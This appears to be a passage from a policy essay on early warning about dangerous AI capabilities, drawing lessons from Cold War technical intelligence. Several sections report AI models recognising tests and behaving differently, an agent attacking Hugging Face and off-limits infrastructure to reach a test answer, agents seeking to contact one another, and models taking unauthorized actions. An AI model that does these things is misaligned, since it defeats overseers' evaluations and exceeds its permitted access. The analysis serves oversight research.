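Thresholds need replacing as models improve, and a good test takes time to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into it the first time AISI used it. At the doubling time AISI estimated in February, cyber horizons would have doubled while it was building the test.

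The test still clearly separated two generations of models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But GPT-6 Astra had been available to some customers since September, and AISI announced Astra's result in December, too late to warn that models were approaching this ability.

The test also has limits as evidence of danger. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. AISI nevertheless considers its findings a minimum, since the models might have done better with more money or a human helper.

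An evaluator can preserve the trend by running old and new tests on the same models. METR did this when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, and most fell within the earlier confidence intervals. METR could not retest all 33, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older models. Evaluators therefore need the next test ready while the current one still produces some failures.

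An agreement on thresholds should also cover periods when models score near the top of the current test and no harder one is ready. Officials could treat near-perfect scores as a warning indicator and assume that the next model will be above the threshold until its developer shows otherwise. This would produce some false alarms and delay some harmless models, but the alternative is to have no measurement when models are improving fastest.

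## Capabilities that appear only at release or in use

Critics of warning about AI argue either that progress comes in steps too small to justify an alarm, or that new abilities appear suddenly, with no earlier steps to watch for. These objections seem to contradict each other, but both can be right because people inside and outside a company see the same progress on different schedules.

Suppose a company's internal models double in ability every four months, and it releases one every eight months. Its researchers see a small improvement every month, while the public sees no change for eight months and then a model four times as capable. Something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*. Outsiders saw a single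 step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, although the company had seen two.

The choice of scale can also make a steady advance look like a jump. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. On the standard version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent. In percentage points, the second gain is more than seven times the first. But if we divide each score by its distance from 100 percent, as we would to calculate odds, each result is about twenty times the one before. These aren't true odds, because the scores measure efficiency, and a forecaster who had seen only the first gain couldn't have relied on the pattern.

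Insiders are sometimes surprised too. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year below 20 percent, though their criteria were slightly stricter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. In comments reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that people at a frontier laboratory usually know where the frontier is "months before anyone else," but that this result had surprised even many of his colleagues.

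A capability can surprise outsiders for at least four reasons. The company may know about it and not disclose it. Perhaps nobody tested for it. Someone may unlock it later with better tools or prompts. Or the model may detect a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

### The debate over emergent abilities

By 2022, researchers were already arguing about sudden jumps in capability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. One example was two- and three-digit arithmetic, on which small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and the 13-billion-parameter version did much better.

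Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute apparent jumps in ability to the way models are scored. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-symbol answer only if every symbol is right. If its accuracy on each symbol rises from 80 to 90 to 99 percent, its score rises from 11 to 35 to 90 percent. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they examined on a large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, both of which can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

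Later work gave each side some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even with more forgiving scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that giving weaker models extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, the researchers could use this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

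Governments may care most about the all-or-nothing score, because an attack that needs ten steps can fail if any one step fails. But evaluators can get earlier warning by scoring the steps separately. They would then see the success rate per step rise from 80 to 90 percent while most complete attacks still failed.

### What companies know before the public

Mathematics provides the best public evidence of how far internal models can be ahead of released ones, because OpenAI has repeatedly published results from models it had not released. After the Olympiad result, it said it had no plans to release that model or a similar one in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. In February 2026 it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, as described in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). While evaluating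 another unreleased model, it found a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which it published in May. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

The largest disclosure came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model that it neither named nor released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it considered significant into 372 families. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which customers can already buy. In September, OpenAI had announced that the model had solved more than 100 open problems but had not said which ones, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

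Some of the results may be wrong. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others. By then about 42 percent of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Those proofs are good evidence that the model could do advanced mathematics when no customer could test it. However, a computer check does not show that a result is new or important.

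A group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The group wants people to be able to understand and check the results. That is reasonable, but if laboratories agreed, outsiders would lose one of their few regular ways to see what unreleased models can do.

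These glimpses are also selective, since a company has more reason to publicize new proofs than dangerous abilities. Analysts should not be reassured if a company publishes remarkable proofs and nothing about hacking. The proofs may even be weak evidence that the model has improved at other kinds of long, checkable work.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

OpenAI did give early notice of one dangerous ability. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or plan and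 carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The evidence came from tests over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It gave this warning far more quickly than it reported the Medicare breach. The warning was ambiguous, and Copple thinks governments should plan to act on warnings of this kind. Grabo would probably have objected to the wording, because a reader could not tell whether OpenAI thought the chance was 5 percent or 80 percent.

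On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. In a separate test built from recently disclosed flaws, it also found and used two flaws that were still unknown. Also on 1 September, OpenAI said a broadly available version was coming soon but declined to say when, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later.

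Outsiders therefore had 27 days' notice that Astra might be Critical and two days' notice that it was. In practice, defenders had somewhat longer, because OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The ability may have existed well before 7 August. OpenAI was already working with Astra by then, since it responded to the test results by pausing internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements. Its announcements that month do not give the date employees first used the model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring had focused on internal deployment and the largest training runs, and had not covered every use of tools. OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools only after 7 August. Staff may therefore have been running a Critical model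 under weaker controls for an unknown period.

OpenAI now requires a model of this class to pass alignment tests before employees can use it as a coding agent, and it restricts the model's use for an initial period. This should produce evidence of some dangers earlier, but the company still decides when to tell anyone else.

### Abilities nobody had tested for

OpenAI already knew before July 2026 that its models were good at hacking, and had been treating new ones as High, the level below Critical, since February. The attack on Hugging Face revealed how far agents would go when stuck on a difficult test.

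OpenAI wrote a test for this only afterwards. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 percent of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards and chose difficult tasks deliberately, so the figure for Sol is weak evidence about ordinary use. But a result close to that before July would have been a clear warning.

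The attack also led OpenAI to start testing whether agents try to contact one another. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on the same tasks, 43 percent of attempts included speculation about other agents and how to reach them. The system card acknowledges that none of its tests covers communication between agents working for the same user, although employees had already noticed such communication during internal testing.

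A test that is too easy can also miss an ability. OpenAI began posing more unsolved problems after its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Perfect scores on those benchmarks could not have distinguished a very good student from a model that could prove new theorems.

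Cold War indicator lists had much the same weakness, as the closure of the Berlin border showed in 1961. AI evaluators have the advantage that they can keep a model and retest it when someone thinks of a new danger. They can also search old records, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach, but both methods work only after someone has thought to look.

### New abilities from an old model

A model's performance depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used features designed by OpenAI.

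ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in its memory. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none," and it scored lower with the Standard harness at every setting.

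The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which many people compared with Astra's 99.9 percent, came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, is still very large, so a better harness explains only part of Astra's result.

Sol is an even simpler example, because the public could already use it. In July OpenAI reran Sol on the public set of games with retained reasoning and condensed histories turned on. Its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as much output text, the company reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model itself had not changed, so anyone relying on the earlier score would have underestimated what it could already do.

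OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers get. The ARC Prize Foundation prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, since every model then works under the same conditions. Both are sensible for different purposes. A warning staff needs comparable scores to follow a trend. To judge danger, it should use the best harness an attacker could plausibly build, and even that result is only a minimum. OpenAI's system card describes its own evaluations as a "lower bound" because longer runs, more training or new ways of using the model could reveal more capability.

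Giving a model longer to think can have a similar effect. Members of the team behind the 2025 Olympiad result told Scientific American that late in the project they increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours and got "surprising gains." A developer can try longer thinking times before release, but will find it harder to anticipate the tools that thousands of users will build in the following year.

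### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of tests in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one OpenAI training run. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also gave evidence that this awareness affected behavior. Models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers reduced that awareness.

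Other companies' models also show signs of recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that explicit awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. The paper also reports an experiment in which 12 models judged whether each of 746 records came from a test or a real conversation. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would correctly identify the test about 76 percent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

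That experiment measured what models can do when asked, but not how often they think about tests unprompted or whether they act on their suspicions. Reading their written reasoning would not fully answer those questions, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Apollo had three days before Astra's release to test it for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6 percent of Astra's samples expressed awareness of being evaluated. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

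A passed safety test is less reassuring if a dangerous model can recognize the test and behave well during it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes a certain test, and a dangerous one passes 20 percent of the time if it does not recognize the test. A pass should then lower the official's estimate to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model recognizes the test half the time and always passes when it does, it will pass 60 percent of the time, and a pass should lower the estimate only to about 6 percent. If it always recognizes the test, a pass should leave the estimate at 10 percent.

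OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested does not explain all of Astra's good behavior. It replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' coding work and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actions produced 53 percent fewer serious flags. The reduction was about 57 percent when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test. This comparison cannot rule out awareness that neither model put into words.

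Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real while attacking simulated targets outside its assignment. Those results are less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then took unauthorized actions. A model that misjudges its surroundings may therefore be more dangerous in use than its test results indicate.

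Most of this evidence is about behavior, and it is weaker evidence that models hide their skills. Evaluators can partly protect themselves by basing tests on real work and by checking records of actual use for dangerous actions. OpenAI replayed real tasks, for example, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work, which several models had done.

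### Where warning evidence first exists

The first evidence of a dangerous ability usually exists inside the company, often before the model is finished. Different people can see this evidence at different stages of the model's life.

| Stage | Evidence that may first appear | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rising scores in unfinished versions, or more reasoning about tests | Research staff, and embedded evaluators if their terms allow it |
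| First internal tests | A dangerous ability for which someone has written a test | Safety staff, and anyone the company tells |
| Internal deployment | Unauthorized actions during ordinary work | The company's monitors, and sometimes the people affected |
| Outside testing before release | Problems that the company missed or underestimated | Government institutes and groups such as Apollo |
| Release | Results from independent tests and other harnesses | Anyone with access to the model |
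| Use | Abilities that new tools unlock, and new kinds of misuse | Users, attackers, victims and the company's monitors |

A government that wants the earliest notice should ask to hear about worrying results when a company first gets them. For Astra, that would have meant 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. Waiting until the company was certain would have delayed the notice by more than three weeks. Earlier tests might have given the government even more time, because the date of the August results depended on when OpenAI chose to run the tests.

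Early access would help most with abilities that a company knows about and keeps to itself. It would help less with abilities that no one has tested for, and least with those that depend on tools that do not yet exist. Warning about the last two kinds has to continue after release, when many more people can look for dangerous abilities but anyone who wants to misuse the model already has access to it.

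## Cold War warning about weapons technology

Cold War agencies also had to judge what weapons a rival would soon be able to build. This was the job of technical intelligence, the study of foreign science and weapons. The foreword to Grabo's textbook distinguishes warning from long-range estimates of this kind, and her colleagues dropped slow weapons programs from their indicator lists. For frontier AI, estimates of those slow programs may be a closer precedent than warning. An analyst could estimate when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb without evidence that it had decided to use one.

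Technical intelligence tries to spare a government technological surprise. The public may still be surprised by something officials expected.

A technical analyst started with the weapon and asked what it required, whereas an indications analyst looked for departures from peacetime routine. For example, a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, so the technical analyst estimated how much ore the rival had, which plants it had built, and how long the same steps had taken in the analyst's own country. Once the rival began testing, aircraft and radar could detect the results. The technical analyst usually produced a date or a number, with a range, and did not have to say whether an attack was coming.

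### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA reported that it would most probably have one in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest.

The agency had little information about the Soviet bomb program. In October 1946, its analysts first estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and they warned that such projections were "at best educated guesswork" (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). Over the next two years they leaned increasingly toward 1953, which narrowed the estimate but moved it further from the actual date.

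They relied mainly on the supply of uranium. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, and it and its allies restricted exports of equipment that the Soviets could use to process uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore. By 1946, however, it was mining deposits in the Urals that were low-grade but adequate.

The CIA had evidence that its uranium figures were wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant. Analysts calculated from the amount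 of calcium that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

This was highly specific evidence, like the field hospitals near Ukraine in 2022. But the analysts trusted the geological surveys more, though they were weaker evidence. In June 1947 they reported that the calcium seemed to be for two large plutonium reactors, then argued from the surveys that the Soviets did not have enough ore to run them and that the program must be going badly. Steury suggests that many of the analysts were scientists accustomed to hard data and uncomfortable with reports from spies.

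The same report gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date, assuming the Soviets had just reached the stage of a small experimental reactor and would advance at the American pace. The United States took about 31 months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb test, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950.

The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946. If the Soviets had then taken 31 months to test a bomb, as the Americans had, they would have tested one in July 1949, a month before they actually did. Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, partly because Soviet scientists had help from spies and knew a bomb was possible. The match may be a coincidence, since the Soviets had worse ore as well as stolen secrets. Even so, the American pace would have given a much better forecast than the assumption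 that the Soviets would be slower.

The analysts also misread some of the steps they were watching. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the CIA tracked Soviet production of heavy water, which can be used in making plutonium, without knowing that the Soviets had chosen a reactor that used graphite instead. A 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive cites evidence that the Soviets had finished a plant resembling those that extract plutonium. The estimate allowed for this in its earliest date for a Soviet bomb but suggested that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract.

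An analyst who judges Chinese AI by its supply of advanced chips could repeat the uranium mistake. The shortage of good ore did handicap the Soviets, and a shortage of chips can handicap an AI laboratory. But a rival may find another source or learn to manage with less, as DeepSeek seemed to do in 2025.

The United States discovered the test because it had prepared to detect one. Burr (2009) describes how an Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September collected radioactive particles on its filters. The particles set off the 112th alert from a detection network that had begun routine operation that spring. The previous 111 alerts all had natural causes. After more flights and laboratory tests, President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts who had not been following the scientific work had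 again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet test.

The CIA's director told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only a few months. That was roughly true of the earliest date the agency had given for a Soviet bomb, but the date it considered most probable was wrong by almost four years. Truman's announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who had hoped to keep the test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own program. By April 1950, NSC 68, an American government report, was calling for massive military spending, partly in response to the Soviet bomb.

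A detection network is a sensible precaution when forecasts of dates are poor. It would be harder to build one for frontier AI, because training a dangerous model doesn't release radioactive dust as a nuclear test can. The nearest equivalent is monitoring inside the company that trains the model.

### When scientists stop publishing

The Soviet Union had learned of the American project partly from the absence of published research. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped to make two years earlier, that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He found no response, and saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether, though it had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. Flerov concluded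 that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build a bomb.

He was right that the Americans were working on one. It is hard to tell how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on atomic research there. His inference was strong because the silence covered one promising subject, and the missing authors were the people most likely to be working on it.

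The absence of American papers on fission was a poor guide to how close the United States was to a weapon. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, before their government had decided to build a bomb, because some of them feared that Germany might use the results. A Soviet reader who noticed the gap that year could have inferred that American physicists thought fission might be dangerous, but not that they were close to a weapon.

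American analysts faced a similar silence after the war. Soviet scientists still published in many fields, but they had stopped openly discussing atomic energy when the war began. This suggested that the Soviet Union was interested in a bomb, which the CIA already believed, but didn't indicate when it might have one. By March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the country, so silence on any one subject revealed very little.

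AI companies have ordinary reasons to withhold technical details. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. A company that finds a profitable technique will probably keep it secret whether or not it is dangerous. If it would do so equally often in either case, its secrecy is not evidence of danger (the likelihood ratio is one).

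A narrower gap in publication could still be a useful warning. A company that publishes results from the same hacking tests with every model might leave one out, or several researchers who have written about automated AI research might all stop publishing while their colleagues continue. These changes have fewer innocent explanations than a general policy of secrecy. An official could also ask the company what had changed, which Flerov could not do.

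### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The CIA had told President Dwight Eisenhower to expect something like it, but the launch shocked the American press and public, and many people blamed the agency.

Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* traces US estimates of when the Soviets could launch a satellite. In December 1955 the intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could launch a simple one by 1958. In March 1957 they said it could happen that year. Their evidence included what they knew of Soviet missiles, the careers of Soviet scientists, and the Soviets' frequent public statements about their plans, which they made little effort to hide.

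Analysts had more trouble interpreting activity at the launch site. In April 1957 new information suggested that the Soviets were preparing to launch either a satellite or an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Much the same rocket could be used for either. Better photographs of the rocket would not have solved this problem of dual use, in which one technology serves both civilian and military purposes.

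The analysts never settled on a date for the launch. In July 1957 the director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, wrote that the evidence was too thin to give even a probability for when it might occur. That month the agency also received a report that a Soviet scientist had told a colleague the launch would be in September or October. On 30 September, four days before Sputnik was in orbit, the CIA circulated another report in which a Soviet scientist said the satellite was still being tested.

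Ryan and Keeley consider this a success of strategic warning without tactical warning. Their article appeared in the CIA's journal, and Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) reports that the intelligence historian Vince Houghton suspected some of the records behind such accounts were written to protect the agency. But the estimates predate the launch, so they are good evidence that officials were warned.

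They are weaker evidence that the CIA could forecast dates. A 1958 internal review acknowledged that the agency had said the Soviets *could* launch a satellite in 1957, not that they would. The agency could still have claimed to be right if the Soviets had waited until 1959. Another review found that the March estimate had rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

Eisenhower had also received advice about how the public might react. In 1954 Richard Bissell, a CIA official, urged the United States to launch the first satellite for prestige, and others repeated his advice. Eisenhower preferred a more scientific satellite that would not interfere with military missiles, although one proposed by the Army could have been ready a year sooner. He did not think coming second mattered much. Few members of Congress had heard the CIA's estimate, and when Eisenhower tried to reassure the country,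 he did not reveal what the agency knew. A government that receives secret warnings about AI could face a similar public reaction if it decides that a foreign advance is harmless and does not explain why.

### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American agencies made the opposite mistake. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had cut their projection for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the actual number at four, so even the reduced projection was 35 to 50 times that.

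The agencies knew a good deal about the missile itself because they could monitor its test flights, but they knew very little about how many the Soviets were making. In an unpublished note from February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too important to leave them out. According to a 1968 CIA paper, defense planners were also pressing for figures.

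Analysts filled the gap in their evidence with assumptions. They reasoned that the Soviets could build missiles quickly and had every reason to want an advantage while American bombers were vulnerable. They found no launch sites, but they could see so little of the country that they did not treat this as evidence that there were none. That caution was reasonable, but it meant the estimate depended almost entirely on what they thought a sensible Soviet government would do. They later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model, although they could have built them quickly.

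Interested parties also pushed up estimates of Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that in one 1960 estimate the Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile budget, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim. Companies that exaggerate what their AI models can do to impress investors create a similar problem for analysts today.

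Satellites largely settled the question. The first successful American photographic satellite, in August 1960, took more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 previous U-2 spy plane flights. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found only five confirmed or possible launch complexes and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still thought there were about 50.

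Partial coverage can rule out a large hidden force. If the Soviets had scattered 40 launch complexes evenly over the likely area, an analyst who could see half of it should have found about 20. Inspectors who could examine half of a country's large data centers could reason similarly about how many secret AI projects it had. But a single project might produce a dangerous model, and inspectors would need nearly complete coverage to rule out even one project.

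The overestimate had political and military effects. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960, although the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. According to the CIA's history, the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. This conclusion favors the agency, but it is plausible because Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts would have caused alarm anyway.

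Some of the confusion came from comparing numbers that measured different things. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that until January 1960 the Defense Department gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could build, not what they probably would build. Critics compared these figures with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. A warning about AI could mislead in the same way if officials compared what a Chinese laboratory might achieve under ideal conditions with what American companies expected to release.

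The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that, after the missile gap, intelligence agencies underestimated Soviet missile and bomber deployments for much longer than the gap had lasted. He called the belief in constant overestimation a "myth" (Wohlstetter 1974). Analysts therefore cannot correct their estimates simply by lowering them.

### Biological weapons in civilian institutes

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or produce biological weapons, but it secretly expanded its program. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the program under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat.

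Western governments suspected that the Soviets were breaking the treaty, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments still did not know how large the program was, and satellites were of limited help because a laboratory that studies plague to make vaccines can look much like one that studies it to make weapons.

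The breakthrough came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. His account came 17 years after the Soviets had signed the treaty. A second senior official, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland.

The Soviets made the opposite error about the United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969. Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that they did not believe the United States would be so foolish. Neither side could easily have corrected its mistake by counting laboratories.

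Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, is probably the Cold War case most like frontier AI. Its buildings, equipment and much of its research had legitimate uses, and whether the work was dangerous depended on what the people inside were trying to do. The case supports giving more weight to whistleblowers and embedded evaluators than to data on electricity use. But even senior staff at Biopreparat did not know why the leadership had made its most important decisions, and an AI researcher may likewise know what a model can do without knowing what the company plans to do with it.

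### Forecasting without a date

The US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, later tried to adapt technical intelligence to a world where companies made many of the important advances. Its 2005 report for the Defense Intelligence Agency, *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances*, proposed starting with the American military's strengths and asking which technologies could undermine them. Analysts would then judge how easily an adversary could get each technology, how mature it was, and how much harm it could do.

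The report also proposed raising the level of concern as a technology matured. Analysts would first forecast its development and list signs to look for, then watch publications for breakthroughs. They would issue a warning when there was evidence of a working prototype, and an alert when an identified adversary had a usable capability. The first three steps suit AI fairly well, though a frontier company's prototype may be a model that its staff already use every day. The last step requires an adversary, so it would not cover a company that loses control of its own model.

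The council's 2010 report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, criticized occasional forecasts by small groups of experts. Similar experts tend to overlook the same things, and their forecasts soon go out of date. The council proposed a permanent system that would collect ideas from people of many countries, ages and professions. Contributors would imagine disruptive futures and work backward to the signposts that should appear on the way. The system would monitor those signposts and revise its forecasts. It was meant to reduce surprise rather than predict exactly when an invention would arrive.

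This is a sensible response to the failures of 1949 and 1960. A permanent system might have forced analysts to reconsider their uranium figures when the calcium reports arrived. Its main weakness is that outsiders can contribute only what they know. A worldwide panel of biologists could have described how a secret weapons program might work but would have had trouble finding Biopreparat. A panel of AI experts would have the same trouble with an unreleased model.

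In an interview published by RAND, an American research organization, RAND vice president Jim Mitre argues that the government must avoid technological surprise from artificial general intelligence, and that its cyber operators should experiment with the most advanced models to learn what they can do. Such experiments are an advantage over the Cold War, when American analysts could rarely handle a Soviet weapon before it entered service, but they depend on getting access to models early enough.

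### Followers and leaders

Technical intelligence fits frontier AI better than indications and warning does. It can assess a capability that nobody has yet decided to use for harm, and its analysts were used to evidence that could have either a civilian or a military explanation. They also gave their estimates as ranges and revised them, which suits gradual progress.

The analysts' record on dates and quantities is discouraging, though these four cases probably make it look worse than it was, because historians and congressional committees study famous surprises more than routine estimates that turned out to be right. The cases still show that a narrow range can be less reliable than a wide one, and that agreement among analysts adds little confidence when they all rely on the same geological survey.

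Cold War warning also targeted state programs. The Soviet government could hide its work behind closed borders, but American agencies were free to intercept its letters, photograph its factories and recruit its scientists. They are free to do the same to a Chinese laboratory, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, where much of the most advanced AI work takes place.

Followers are also easier to forecast than leaders. By 1946 American analysts knew that an atomic bomb was possible, what it required and how long their own country had taken to build one. An analyst estimating when a Chinese company will match Claude Mythos is in a similar position, and can start from the roughly eight-month lag that IFP reports. Nobody has built the next leading model, so analysts have no earlier program to compare it with. An analyst trying to foresee what it will do is more like an American physicist in 1940, who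 could see that fission might be dangerous but did not know whether a bomb would work.

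## Treating the AI system itself as the adversary

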